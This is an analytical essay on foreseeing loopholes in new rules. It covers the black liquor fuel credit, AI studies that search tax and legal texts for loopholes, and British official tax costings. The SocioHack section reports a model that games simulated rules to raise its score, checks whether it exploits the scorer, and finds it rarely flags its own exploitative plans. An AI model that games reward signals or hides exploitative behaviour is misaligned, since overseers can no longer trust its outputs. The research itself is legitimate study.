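A microsimulation built on fuel-tax records would have included refiners but probably not paper mills. Better estimates of how bus companies respond to a tax credit of 50 cents a gallon wouldn't have added the mills. Paper engineers knew what mills burned and congressional tax staff knew what the new wording covered, but neither group had much reason to study the other's work.

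Once somebody had made the connection, a first estimate would have been fairly easy. A mill had to change almost nothing, so an analyst could have multiplied its usual output of black liquor by 50 cents. In the levy example, by contrast, the forecaster who thought of splitting still did not know what it cost.

In all three claims, Congress offered money for a change in behaviour, and a firm was already doing something on a huge scale that arguably fitted the definition. An analyst in 2005 could have listed every liquid that American industry burns or blends in bulk and checked each against the credit's wording. This would have been tedious, but it required no special foresight. So the second premise is true of the people who costed the credit, but it doesn't follow that nobody could have done better.

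Predicting when people will start using a loophole is a separate difficulty from finding it. An analyst who spotted the butane loophole in 2005 and forecast billions of dollars in claims from the first year would have looked wrong for more than a decade.

### Arguments that some strategies must stay hidden

Karl Popper gave a reason to think that better searching has limits. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict by scientific means. Anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. A new tax scheme is also a piece of knowledge, so a forecaster can't predict its details without inventing it.

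Popper's argument doesn't rule out a drafter inventing the scheme before the paper companies do. It is a serious obstacle only when a scheme depends on something that doesn't exist yet, such as a new industrial process or a future court ruling. Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions. Black liquor had been used as a fuel for 70 years, and the main unknown was how the IRS would interpret the law.

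Economists who study incomplete contracts, notably Oliver Hart, start from the fact that two companies signing a long contract can't list everything that might happen, so it matters who decides the cases they left out. Statutes have the same gaps, and the IRS filled one in the paper companies' favour and another against the refiners. A model that treats the law as a fixed formula can't represent those decisions.

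Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied in 1999 that people who can't describe future events may still be able to estimate what those events would be worth to them. In their model, such estimates can be enough to achieve what a complete contract would. The result is about contracts, but a drafter who had never heard of black liquor could similarly have asked how much the credit would cost if every liquid of plant or animal origin that industry already burned turned out to qualify. The answer would have been alarming, particularly since the credit had no upper limit on the amount claimed, as the Senate Finance Committee later noted.

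Leo Katz, a law professor, thinks loopholes come from the structure of law and would survive even very careful drafting. In *Why the Law Is So Perverse* (2011), he compares exploiting them to manipulating a vote. Law has to weigh several considerations, much as an election has to combine several voters' preferences, and no method of combining them avoids odd results.

Suppose a legislature has three aims and ranks fuels A, B and C by each. The first aim gives the order A, B, C, the second gives B, C, A, and the third gives C, A, B. One fuel beats another if it does better on two of the three aims. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No fuel is best overall, and a party can decide the winner if it controls which two fuels the law compares.

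The paper companies benefited from something similar. Black liquor with a little diesel added looks good compared with pure diesel, which the mills were not going to burn. The credit did not require a comparison with the pure black liquor they had been burning for decades, which would have made the mixture look bad.

If Katz is right, a patch that closes one loophole may open another or sacrifice one of the law's aims, which is a reason to expect loopholes in every complex rule. These loopholes need not be hard to find. If they arise in regular ways, a searcher who understands the structure may find them more easily.

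### Kinds of tax avoidance

The argument also matters less when fewer strategies need to be in the model by name. In 1985 the economist Joseph Stiglitz sorted tax avoidance into three classes. Taxpayers can shift income to someone who pays less tax, turn it into a kind of income with a lower rate, or defer the tax to a later year. A modeller can represent all three without knowing any particular scheme, using only the tax rates, the dates and an assumed cost of moving income.

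Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, add a fourth class to Stiglitz's three. They call it "legal cleverness", in which taxpayers use the wording of the law to escape tax altogether, and they think Stiglitz left it out because economic models handle it badly. Of the 36 American schemes they collected, 21 belong to this class. Ten defer tax, five shift income between taxpayers, and none relies on one kind of income being taxed at a lower rate than another. Black liquor comes closest to legal cleverness, although the mills collected money instead of escaping tax.

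The count of 21 out of 36 doesn't measure how common legal cleverness is. Most of the schemes come from a list of transactions the IRS had singled out, and the collection excludes schemes that depend on disputed valuations. The count also gives a scheme that cost $10 million the same weight as one that cost $10 billion. It does show that a model limited to Stiglitz's three classes would leave out many schemes that the IRS has already had to deal with.

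### New schemes from old parts

The best reply to the argument is that most new schemes recombine things that somebody already knows, so a wide enough search could find them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues write that all novel tax strategies use existing legal components in unexpected ways, and one of the language models they tested produced a strategy that appears to be new. The butane claim fits this well, since it needed no new technology and hardly any new behaviour, just a reading of one undefined term alongside a familiar fact about gasoline.

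A search wide enough to find such schemes can be very large. Suppose a drafter has 1,000 facts that might matter, including the new rule, tax provisions, industrial processes and financial contracts, and that a scheme combines the new rule with three other facts. There are about 166 million such combinations. At a tenth of a cent each, checking them all would cost about $166,000, which is trivial compared with a $9 billion mistake. If schemes need a fifth fact, there are about 41 billion combinations, and checking them would cost about $41 million. A real search would also have to cover far more than 1,000 facts.

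Mistakes by the checker are a worse problem than the cost. If it wrongly approves one set in a thousand, the search through 166 million sets produces about 166,000 false alarms, and a tax lawyer has to read each one. A language model avoids most of this work and expense by considering only combinations that seem plausible, but it may skip the odd pairings, like paper mills and motor fuel, that the drafters also overlooked.

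Any such list will also lack some facts, such as private contracts, unpublished IRS rulings and inventions five years away. The original argument still holds for schemes that depend on those facts.

### Evidence that would decide

One way to judge the reply is to take a large sample of past schemes and find out when the last fact needed to foresee each one became public. If that was usually before the rule took effect, a better search could have found most of them. Refiners could arguably have made the butane claim as soon as the credit began in October 2006. The black liquor case is less clear, because an IRS interpretation in September 2008 reportedly cleared the way for the mills. Before that, an analyst could have foreseen the claim but not been sure that the IRS would accept it.

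Current language models have almost certainly read about black liquor, so a fair test needs a new law. The model would list the likely strategies, and the testers would seal the list before the law takes effect and later compare it with what firms do. The score should count money as well as strategies. If the other uses of the fuel credit had cost the projected $61 million, a list that named all of them and missed only black liquor would have covered less than 1% of the cost. The test would also have to run for more than five years, because a five-year test would have marked butane as a false alarm.

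Drafters can roughly estimate how many strategies they have missed by borrowing a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams search a draft separately. One finds 40 workable strategies and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's strategies. If it also found half of all workable strategies, there are 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so both teams missed about ten. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, as they would if both used the same AI model. It also leaves out any strategy that depends on a fact neither team could have known.

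## How well AI finds loopholes before a rule takes effect

Scoring a sealed list of predictions about a new law would take years, so researchers have mostly used a quicker test. They take an old rule whose loopholes are known, withhold the loopholes from an AI system, and see whether it finds them. Some of these systems search a version of the law that people have translated into computer code, some pit simulated tax planners against simulated auditors, and some use a language model to read the legal text.

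### Searching law written as code

Once a tax rule is written as a formula, a computer can try one corporate structure after another to find the one that pays the least tax. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) built a prototype that does this, described in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* They tested it on the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

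The simulated multinational starts as one American company with a patent. The patent can earn $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland, but only where a local company owns or licenses it. The multinational can set up a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it. A company that takes out a licence pays 90% of its revenue for it. About a dozen legal provisions, translated into code, determine which structures are possible and what tax each company owes. The program builds structures step by step, favouring those that keep more profit after tax but trying others too.

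The licensing structure affects how much tax is due on the German revenue. A German subsidiary with $300 million in revenue pays $270 million of it to a Dutch company to license the patent. If the Dutch company licenses the patent from an Irish one, it passes on $243 million. The Irish company is managed from Bermuda, so under the rules of the time, Irish tax did not apply to most of that money.

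To separate loopholes from ordinary planning, Fratrič and colleagues compared only structures that did business in all four countries. These structures all earn the same revenue, so they would keep about the same profit in an ideal tax system. But when the researchers sorted them by profit, it rose in sharp steps. In the most profitable group, each of two Dutch provisions appeared about 2.9 times per structure, against 0.6 times or less in the other groups. A second program, which learns logical rules from examples, then recovered the outline of the known scheme.

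This comparison directly tests for regulatory arbitrage. Applied to the invented city's data-centre ordinance, it would show that three subsidiaries pay less than one company running the same machines. Nobody has to suspect the subsidiary trick beforehand, as long as the action set includes forming a subsidiary.

In the prototype, however, the researchers chose the countries and provisions knowing which scheme they hoped to find. They included Bermuda, for example, only as a tax haven. The program still had to combine the provisions into a scheme, but a drafter would first have to decide which of many thousands of provisions to translate into code. Translation was also the main bottleneck. Fratrič and colleagues tried to automate it with language models, but in early 2025 even the larger ones did not do it well enough. Models have become much better at writing code since then, so this has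 probably become easier. Someone still has to decide which reading of an ambiguous provision to encode, or encode several and search each one.

### Tax planners against auditors

Tax schemes also change in response to enforcement. After American auditors changed their methods to detect a tax shelter called BOSS, a variant known as Son of BOSS got past them. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, tried to anticipate moves like this by letting two populations evolve against each other. One population consists of tax schemes, each a sequence of transactions. The other consists of audit score sheets, which give suspicion points to particular kinds of transaction. The points on a sheet must add up to 1, because auditors can't pursue everything. The fitness of a scheme is

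$$d\,(1 - s)$$

where $d$ is the loss that it lets the taxpayer deduct and $s$ is its audit score, which stands for the chance of an audit. A scheme worth $80 with a 90% chance of an audit scores 8, while one worth $50 with a 10% chance scores 45. The score sheets have the opposite aim. In each generation the program keeps the fitter members of both populations, recombines them and makes small random changes.

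The test case was a documented scheme called iBOB, in which a taxpayer uses a trust he controls to raise the recorded cost of a property so that selling it shows no gain. The search found iBOB in 34% of runs when the score sheets had no item that could detect it, but the auditors kept their advantage throughout when the sheets included one. In a third experiment, every sheet had to ignore one item. New schemes then spread quickly, the sheets caught up more slowly, and the cycle repeated. Hemberg and colleagues designed this experiment to produce cycles, so it is weak evidence that real tax enforcement moves in cycles.

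The search space was also very small. Every transaction had to fit a hand-written grammar with five parties and ten possible assets, which allows 2,500 transactions. iBOB needs only two transactions, so a computer could try all of the roughly 6 million ordered pairs. An earlier MIT project, *Simulating tax evasion using agent based modelling And evolutionary search* (2014), had recovered both iBOB and Son of BOSS by a similar method.

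*Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025) gave both roles to language models, with one proposing transactions and the other writing patterns to detect them. The planner consistently found iBOB, along with variants that worked better than the known ones, and the two sides again went through cycles. But the thesis set out to find iBOB, and the model's training data may have described it, so the improvement on the earlier 34% could come from either a better search or recall of that data.

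Badhe (2025), in *LegalSim*, applied a related idea to lawsuits. A simulated plaintiff and defendant choose among 13 moves, such as requesting documents or offering to settle, and a simulated judge rules on them with set probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o played some of the parties, and a program trained by trial and error played others. They produced sequences of moves that follow court procedure but wear the opponent down, such as repeated moderate requests for documents with settlement offers in between. The trained program was rewarded directly for adding to its opponent's burden, which makes this result less surprising. Badhe acknowledges that the findings are not yet grounded in real court data.

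### Language models reading the law

A language model can work on the legal text directly, so nobody has to translate it or write a grammar. The most careful test of this in tax is Shelter Check, Blair-Stanek and colleagues' collection of 36 American schemes. A tax lawyer needed at least nine hours to reconstruct each scheme, because the public sources leave out the details on purpose. Each entry gives the legal provisions involved, some facts about the taxpayer, the goal, and the steps that reach it.

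In the hardest test, models saw everything except the steps and had to devise a scheme themselves. A tax expert graded the results from 0 to 3, giving a 3 to any scheme that worked both legally and commercially, even if it was nothing like the known one. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, earned a 3 on 11 of the 36, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, on 7. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents for the one scheme that appeared to be new and found no sign of it.

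Blair-Stanek and colleagues doubt that the models were reproducing schemes from their training data, because a model that had memorised them would have scored higher. But a model might have memorised only the ones it got right. Better evidence against memorisation is that the models' schemes usually differed from the known ones.

However, the prompt revealed much of the answer by including the goal and the provisions to combine. With black liquor, the hard part was connecting a motor-fuel credit with paper mills, so a prompt that included both would have left little to discover. A drafter starts with the new rule but doesn't know which other provisions or industries matter.

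Checking a scheme turned out to be difficult too. For each scheme the researchers wrote a version with one altered step that made it fail. They then asked three models from the first half of 2025 whether it was "viable", meaning that it had enough legal basis for a taxpayer to hope to avoid penalties. The right answer was always no. The same models also graded schemes that o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had devised. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between their grades and the expert's, where 1 would mean the same ranking:

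| Model | Broken schemes called viable, out of 36 | Correlation with expert's grades |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 0.30 |

Claude Sonnet 4 never gave a 0, and it graded half the schemes more generously than the expert did. All three models were right every time on a stricter question, whether the broken scheme was legally correct. But the researchers had revised the broken steps until the models answered correctly, so the perfect score is little evidence of reliability.

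These errors matter most when few candidate schemes work. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 work. A checker that passes a third of the broken ones, as o3 did, leaves a tax lawyer with about 340 to read. The earlier example of a search through combinations of facts assumed a checker that was wrong only once in a thousand. The broken schemes in Shelter Check were designed to be near misses, though, and most broken schemes are easier to reject.

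*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested AI models on a task closer to a drafter's job. Lawyers took real legislation on subjects such as food safety and data privacy and made small changes that stopped it from working as intended. In one case they narrowed a few definitions, so that conduct the law should have banned became legal. Six models were given the relevant sections of the original and altered texts. They were prompted to act as reviewers for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel and look for critical failures, gaps or loopholes before the law took effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the flaw 10% of the time, with a margin of error of plus or minus 13.5 percentage points. o3 found it 6.7% of the time, and the other four models about 5% or less.

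The scoring accepted only one answer per puzzle, so a model that found a different but real flaw got no credit. Even so, the scores are very low for models that could compare the two texts. The results fit the suspicion that much of the success in Shelter Check came from knowing the goal, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

All the models in both studies are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a drafter could find with AI today and probably understate it.

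### SocioHack: a score and no instructions to cheat

In Shelter Check, the prompt asked for a tax strategy. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model would find loopholes if it was only trying to raise a score. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 40 are invented and 32 recreate real rules, on subjects from insider trading to airline tickets, as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes.

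Two models take part. The player, in the main experiment a small open-weight model called Qwen3-30B, writes plans. The simulator, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, works out what each plan earns. A round goes as follows:

1. The player reads the rule, its own role, a list of what earns and loses points, and all patches so far. In the airline case, it is a traveller who earns a point for each dollar saved and 50 points for arriving.
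2. It writes six plans in ordinary language.
3. The simulator matches each plan to a hidden list of actions, applies hidden rules about what those actions lead to, and adds up the points.
4. A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. A valid plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group.
5. Training adjusts the player so that plans with above-average rewards become more likely. This is reinforcement learning.
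6. A model writes a patch for each successful loophole and adds it to the rule for the next round.

The hidden action set keeps the player from simply trying combinations off a list. After ten rounds it has written 60 plans. Gemini then compares them with the amendments that closed loopholes in reality. Recall is the share of those amendments whose loophole at least one plan targeted. Precision is the share of the plans that targeted one. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that use the same number of plans but no training:

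| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once, with no feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Breeding new plans from high-scoring ones | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |

Reinforcement learning did best on both measures. Yet the untrained player, writing 60 plans in one go, already covered 53.75% of the amendments, and training added only 7.5 percentage points. Drafters can therefore get most of the benefit by asking an ordinary model for 60 plans, which takes little compute and no training. Four other small open-weight models, trained in the same way as the player, reached between 46% and 52%.

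Liu and colleagues also ran five of the real rules for 100 rounds instead of ten:

| Rule | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

Loopholes kept appearing throughout the 100 rounds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the patches, many of which blocked a plan as it was worded but not its underlying mechanism. In the city's case, if a patch banned splitting a site among three subsidiaries, a company could use four. A patch based on common ownership would prevent both.

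Patching worked better than the loophole counts suggest. Later loopholes earned less, with the best scores coming in the first half of every run and, in three of the five, within the first dozen or so rounds. By the last round, no plans passed under any rule except the one for airline tickets. But patching can make a rule much longer, and the airline contract ended up with 54 patches. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many of the known loopholes the player eventually found.

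A drafter who uses a model this way can't rely on it to identify the loopholes it finds. When the researchers asked the player whether its own plans were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes. It did better on plans with explicit legal or ethical language, but missed many that relied on ambiguous procedure or on how several institutions interact. Blunt requests are also unreliable, because the player often refused when asked to "hack this system", though it hardly ever refused to write a plan that maximised a score.

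### How much of this is foresight?

A drafter needs to find loopholes that nobody has found yet. The 32 real rules in SocioHack test something easier, because the researchers built each one from loopholes that people had already used and regulators had already closed.

That affects the precision figure most. Each rule in the test has known loopholes, often several, so it is fairly easy for a plan to match at least one. The airline contract has ten amendments to match, and a single plan from the trained player matched nine of them because it was a paragraph listing many ways to save money. A new rule might have one loophole or none, and SocioHack doesn't measure how many false alarms a model raises on a sound rule.

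The known loopholes also shaped the scoring. Suppose a researcher rebuilt the city's ordinance for SocioHack. The hidden list would include splitting a site among subsidiaries, because the researcher knows that companies did so. A plan that mentions subsidiaries would score well, and training would steer the player towards similar plans. A plan that used a trick missing from the list would score nothing. The player can't read the list, but it gradually learns from the rewards what is on it, so an incomplete action set limits this method too. The 60 plans written without feedback avoid this problem, so 53.75% is a better estimate than 61.25% of what the model could find unaided.

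Even 53.75% may partly reflect memory, because the player's training text probably includes news reports, court cases and guides about these loopholes and the amendments that closed them. Liu and colleagues report that on drug patents the player's patches came in the same order as the real reforms: first a fix that Congress made in 2003, then one that resembled a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and then limits found only in bills that Congress has not passed. They present this as an example of the model going beyond the historical record, but a model that had read about drug-patent reform, including the bills, could produce the same sequence. The orders may also match because regulators and a score-maximising model would both find the most profitable loopholes early.

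A smaller worry is that Gemini decided whether each plan targeted the same loophole as an amendment, but people who checked 100 of its decisions agreed with 93. Of the seven errors, three were plans it counted as matches though they only did what the amendment required, and four were real matches it missed. Gemini also ran the simulation, so the player might have learned to write plans that Gemini would score highly instead of plans that would game the rule. To test this, the researchers showed the player pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it was not just exploiting quirks in Gemini's scoring.

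None of these methods estimates how many parties would use a loophole. SocioHack scores one imaginary actor in points, so it could show that splitting a site earns more points, but not whether one company in ten would do it or seven in ten. The closest measure is a severity rating from 1 to 4, which Gemini gave each plan along with a feasibility rating. On the real rules, plans from the breeding method had the highest average severity, 2.9 against 1.9 for reinforcement learning, but they were also the least feasible. A drafter who worked through the list in order of severity would spend a lot of time on schemes that are unlikely to be workable.

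### Loopholes in invented worlds

The 40 invented rules partly address the worry about memory, because no model can have read about how people gamed them. Liu and colleagues took ten types of loophole from the research literature, such as clustering just below a threshold or splitting one applicant into several. For each of the first 20 rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 invented a realistic institution around one or two of these types, and people checked that the loophole was present but not obvious. GPT-5.1 then made the other 20 by moving each rule to a fantasy setting, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, while keeping the incentives the same.

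The player still found many of the planted loopholes. In the fantasy settings, 60 plans written without feedback covered 60.6% of them, and reinforcement learning covered 52.1%. In the realistic settings, the figures were 44.2% and 52.0%. The model can't have achieved these results by remembering particular regulations, so it must be able to work out at least some loopholes from the rule in front of it. Training on the real rules also helped. The best saved version of a player trained only on those rules beat players trained on the invented ones by more than 15 points, though picking the best version biases the comparison in its favor.

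The player trained with reinforcement learning lost its advantage in the fantasy settings, where it did worse than the untrained player. Liu and colleagues point out that each invented rule is weak mainly around one planted loophole, so a player gains less by continuing to search after a patch. The planted loopholes may also be unusually easy for a language model to find, since another language model wrote them on request from familiar types. The results give drafters some encouragement that AI can find familiar weaknesses, such as a badly placed threshold, in an unfamiliar rule.

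The results are less reassuring about cases like black liquor, where the cost came from what paper mills were already burning. Moving a rule to a magical academy prevents the model from recalling the answer, but it also removes the outside facts that many real loopholes depend on, unless the invented world includes them.

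## The record of tax microsimulation and official costings

A finance ministry has to estimate how much each tax change will raise, not just list the loopholes. Britain has an unusually open record of how well officials make these estimates. The Treasury publishes a costing for each measure, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent forecaster created in 2010, states whether it considers the figure reasonable. The OBR has also checked how some of the costings turned out.

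### From tax records to an estimate

The OBR's *Policy costings and our forecast* (2014) describes three steps in costing a tax measure. Officials first forecast a baseline, which is what the tax would raise without the measure. They then apply the new rule to the same people and incomes to get the static estimate. Finally, they adjust that estimate for changes in behaviour.

For income tax, microsimulation handles the first two steps. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, keeps a large set of real tax records for the purpose. An income tax costing in *Budget 2013 policy costings* (2013) applies the old and new tax regimes to the same tax base and takes the difference. Suppose a country taxes income above £10,000 at 20% and plans to raise that allowance to £11,000. Three records each stand for 1,000 people:

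| Income | Tax before | Tax after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,500 | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| £30,000 | £4,000 | £3,800 | £200 |
| £60,000 | £10,000 | £9,800 | £200 |

The change costs £500,000. An analyst who used only the average income would expect everybody to save £200 and put the cost at £600,000.

The records are always somewhat out of date. To cost the 2014 change in the allowance, officials projected forward records from 2011–12. Even so, the OBR considers costings of changes to the rates and allowances of large, established taxes fairly reliable. A new tax has no records of its own. For the 2010 bank levy, officials used banks' published accounts and guessed how fast the banks would reduce their debts, and the guesses were badly wrong.

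### When the behavioural adjustment decides the result

Officials usually express a change in behaviour as an elasticity, which measures how strongly one quantity responds to another in percentage terms. For income tax they use the taxable income elasticity:

$$e = \frac{\%\text{ change in taxable income}}{\%\text{ change in the retention rate}}$$

The retention rate is the share of an extra pound that the taxpayer keeps. At a tax rate of 40%, it is 60%.

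Suppose 1,000 people each have an income of £250,000, and the government raises the tax rate on income above £150,000 from 40% to 50%. The static estimate is an extra £10,000 from each person, or £10 million in total. But the retention rate, the share of each extra pound a person keeps after tax, has fallen from 60% to 50%, a drop of one-sixth. With an elasticity of 0.45, taxable income falls by 7.5%, or £18,750 a person. Each person now pays 50% on £81,250, which is £40,625, compared with £40,000 before the change, so the government gains only £625 from each.

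| Elasticity | Taxable income per person | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £250,000 | +£10 million |
| 0.3 | £237,500 | +£3.75 million |
| 0.45 | £231,250 | +£0.6 million |
| 0.6 | £225,000 | −£2.5 million |

All four rows use the same records and tax formula, so the elasticity alone determines whether the tax rise brings in £10 million or loses money.

HMRC estimated the 0.45 elasticity in a 2012 study of Britain's 50% top rate, and the OBR used it to cost later changes for people on the highest incomes. Officials used 0.03 for changes to the threshold of the 40% rate and zero for recent changes to the personal allowance. The OBR says that academic estimates vary widely, though most agree that people on high incomes respond much more than others.

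Timing makes the elasticity harder to measure. Before the 50% rate began, many company directors paid themselves early to escape it, a practice officials call forestalling. Comparing incomes just before and just after the change would show a large fall, but part of it was income that had only moved to an earlier year.

A reader who sees only the final estimate can't tell how much depends on assumptions like these. Treasury documents such as *Spring Statement 2025* (2025) briefly describe the tax base, method, behavioural adjustments and main uncertainties for each measure. HMRC also publishes a bulletin estimating what standard tax changes would raise. In a letter for the UK's statistics regulator, *Direct effects of illustrative tax changes bulletin*, Kent-Smith (2025) pointed out that the bulletin's estimates come from modelling and not observed data. He asked HMRC to explain its assumptions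 more fully and to consider whether the bulletin should still count as official statistics.

### New acts and attrition rates

An elasticity works best when people do more or less of something they already do. If the price of fuel falls by 1%, the OBR assumes that drivers will buy 0.07% more at first and 0.13% more in the long run. A cross-price elasticity covers drinkers who switch from beer to cider when beer duty rises.

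Elasticities predict responses badly when a rule makes a new act worthwhile. In the levy example, the change from "per firm" to "per site" left the price at $100, so any elasticity would predict no response. Revenue still fell by half, because splitting sites now saved money.

An elasticity can include the effects of avoidance schemes in use when it was measured. The taxable income elasticity combines the effects of shorter hours, emigration and tax planning in one number. Officials' elasticity for a new stamp duty band on homes worth more than £2 million allowed for avoidance, lost sales and pricing just below the threshold. Such elasticities are not structural parameters, because they depend on which schemes are available. They can fall when parliament closes a scheme and rise when an adviser invents one.

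For measures against tax avoidance, officials also allow for schemes that nobody has found yet. They assume that a certain share of the yield (the extra revenue) will disappear as people discover new routes. HMRC calls this attrition and has guidelines for it:

| Type of measure | Yield lost by the end of the forecast, usually five years |
|---|---|
| Narrow rule against one scheme that aggressive avoiders use | 80–100% |
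| Broader rule that still leaves room for substitutes | 50–60% |
| Rule covering a whole regime that less aggressive avoiders use | 20–30% |
| Very broad rule with almost no room for substitutes | 5–10% |

This method estimates how much avoidance will continue without identifying the schemes people will use. An official who picks the top row predicts that nearly everyone caught by a narrow patch will find another way to avoid the tax. The OBR defends the method by arguing that if the government knew all future schemes, it could close them before anyone used them. That is fair, but some substitutes may be easy to find in advance. If an AI search of a draft found several workable ones, officials would have a reason to assume higher attrition or to redraft the rule.

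Attrition also can't exceed 100%, so at most it reduces an expected gain to zero. It can't account for a small subsidy that ends up costing billions, as the one for black liquor did. The method therefore suits measures that collect money much better than measures that pay it out.

### Fifty-nine measures, checked afterwards

Johal and Sousa (2016), in *Anti-avoidance costings*, reviewed 59 measures that the British government had introduced since 2010 to reduce avoidance, evasion, fraud and unpaid debt. They found that most had yields reasonably close to the original estimate, though more fell short than exceeded it. They saw no systematic bias in the totals, but the yield tended to come later than forecast. The original costings put 54% of it in the first two years, and the revised estimates put 44% in that period.

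This record is better than one might expect from the arguments for a limit on foresight, since the people these measures target are already working to pay less tax. But the test was not very demanding. Most measures came within £50 million a year of the original estimate, and many were small. Of the 50 lines in the published list (some of which combine several measures), 21 were expected to raise less than £250 million in total, usually over about five years. A measure of that size could raise nothing and still come within £50 million a year of its estimate.

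The reviewers could also rarely observe how much a measure had raised, because they did not know what people would have paid without it and the government had introduced several overlapping measures. They relied mostly on the judgement of HMRC officials, on receipts, and on re-running the original calculation with newer data. "Close to the estimate" therefore often means that HMRC's second estimate was close to its first. In an extreme example, the expected yield of the UK's general anti-abuse rule rose from £235 million to about £260 million before anyone had referred a case under it. Officials had updated their data and now assumed that the rule would deter people for longer.

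Some of the largest shortfalls had little to do with gaming. HMRC hired a private contractor to look for errors and fraud in tax credits, a benefit for families and low-paid workers. IT problems delayed the work, and the contractor then handled only about a quarter of the expected cases. The expected saving fell from £1.1 billion to about £400 million, which even a perfect simulation of how claimants behave would not have predicted.

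### The UK–Swiss tax agreement

The most costly error concerned British money in Swiss banks. Under an agreement announced in August 2011, account holders who had not declared their money to HMRC could stay anonymous if they paid a one-off charge for tax owed from 2003 to 2012. From 2013 the Swiss would also withhold tax on their investment returns. Account holders could instead disclose their accounts to HMRC, directly or through an existing scheme, the Liechtenstein Disclosure Facility.

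HMRC and ministers said the UK–Swiss tax agreement would raise between £4 billion and £7 billion. The OBR did not certify that estimate at first. It cited doubts about how much British money the deal would cover and how many people would comply, in a passage quoted in Tax Research UK's *The OBR say the UK – Swiss tax deal is full of holes*. A year later it certified a costing of £5.3 billion, with £3.2 billion to come from the one-off charge, £1.2 billion from people who disclosed instead, and £0.9 billion from the withholding tax.

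Johal and Sousa set out how officials had calculated the one-off charge, which began with a payment of 500 million Swiss francs from Switzerland. For the rest, they:

1. started from a consultancy's estimate of private funds across Western Europe;
2. worked out how much of this was taxable British money in Switzerland, using HMRC intelligence, anecdotal estimates and a 2003 figure for Swiss bank deposits;
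3. converted it to pounds and projected it forward;
4. applied the tax rate from the negotiated formula;
5. subtracted money that people would move to another country or disclose to HMRC;
6. subtracted accounts that the banks would fail to identify and tax that HMRC would have recovered anyway;
7. spread the result over the years of the forecast.

The officials expected people to move their money and cut the costing by about 55% to allow for behavioural responses. But by December 2013 the one-off charge had raised only £789 million, according to the OBR's *Tax agreements with offshore centres*. The OBR later put the charge's final yield at £875 million, about 27% of the £3.2 billion in the costing. By January 2016 the whole agreement had raised an estimated £1.4 billion.

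The OBR's explanations were that there had been less money to tax and that people had responded more strongly than expected. British residents may have held less in Swiss banks than officials thought, and more of it belonged to people who had already paid their tax or whose "non-domiciled" status could exempt their foreign income. More money probably went to other offshore centres, and some people may have got round the deal. A higher share than expected also seem to have disclosed their accounts, but each disclosure brought in less, so the OBR cut its estimate of revenue from disclosures by more than half.

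We can't tell from the £875 million which explanation matters more. If the 55% reduction applied evenly, officials' figures imply that the one-off charge would have raised about £7.1 billion without any behavioural response. If they were right about the taxable money, the reduction for behaviour should have been 88%, not 55%. If they were right about behaviour, the taxable money was only about 27% of what they thought. They were probably partly wrong about both.

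The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, had predicted the shortfall. It wrote in 2011 that the agreement was "absolutely riddled with loopholes" and unlikely to raise the official sum, according to Tax Research UK's *Has the UK really got 3.2 billion from the Swiss tax evasion deal* (2013). The campaigners were right about the total, and their warning should have carried more weight. But if much of the money was never in Swiss banks, loopholes only partly explain the shortfall. A language model that listed every way round the agreement would also have given only part of the explanation, because its list would not have shown how much British money Swiss banks held.

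The OBR applied the lesson in its next costings. For a similar arrangement with Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, officials had better data and cut their estimate of British funds by about 80% to exclude money held by people who were non-domiciled or had already paid. They then took off about 60% to allow for behaviour. The expected yield was £1.05 billion, but by 2016 the OBR had lowered this to about £800 million, mainly because fewer people than expected had come forward.

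### Homes held through companies and disguised pay

Officials can also expect too much avoidance. Some owners of expensive British homes held them through companies, which let a buyer avoid stamp duty, the tax on property sales, by purchasing the company instead of the home. In 2012 the government introduced an annual charge of £15,000 to £140,000 on homes worth more than £2 million that were held this way, and a 15% stamp duty on homes newly put into companies. It expected to raise £270 million over four years. By December 2014 the OBR estimated about £900 million, even though the government had since exempted various properties.

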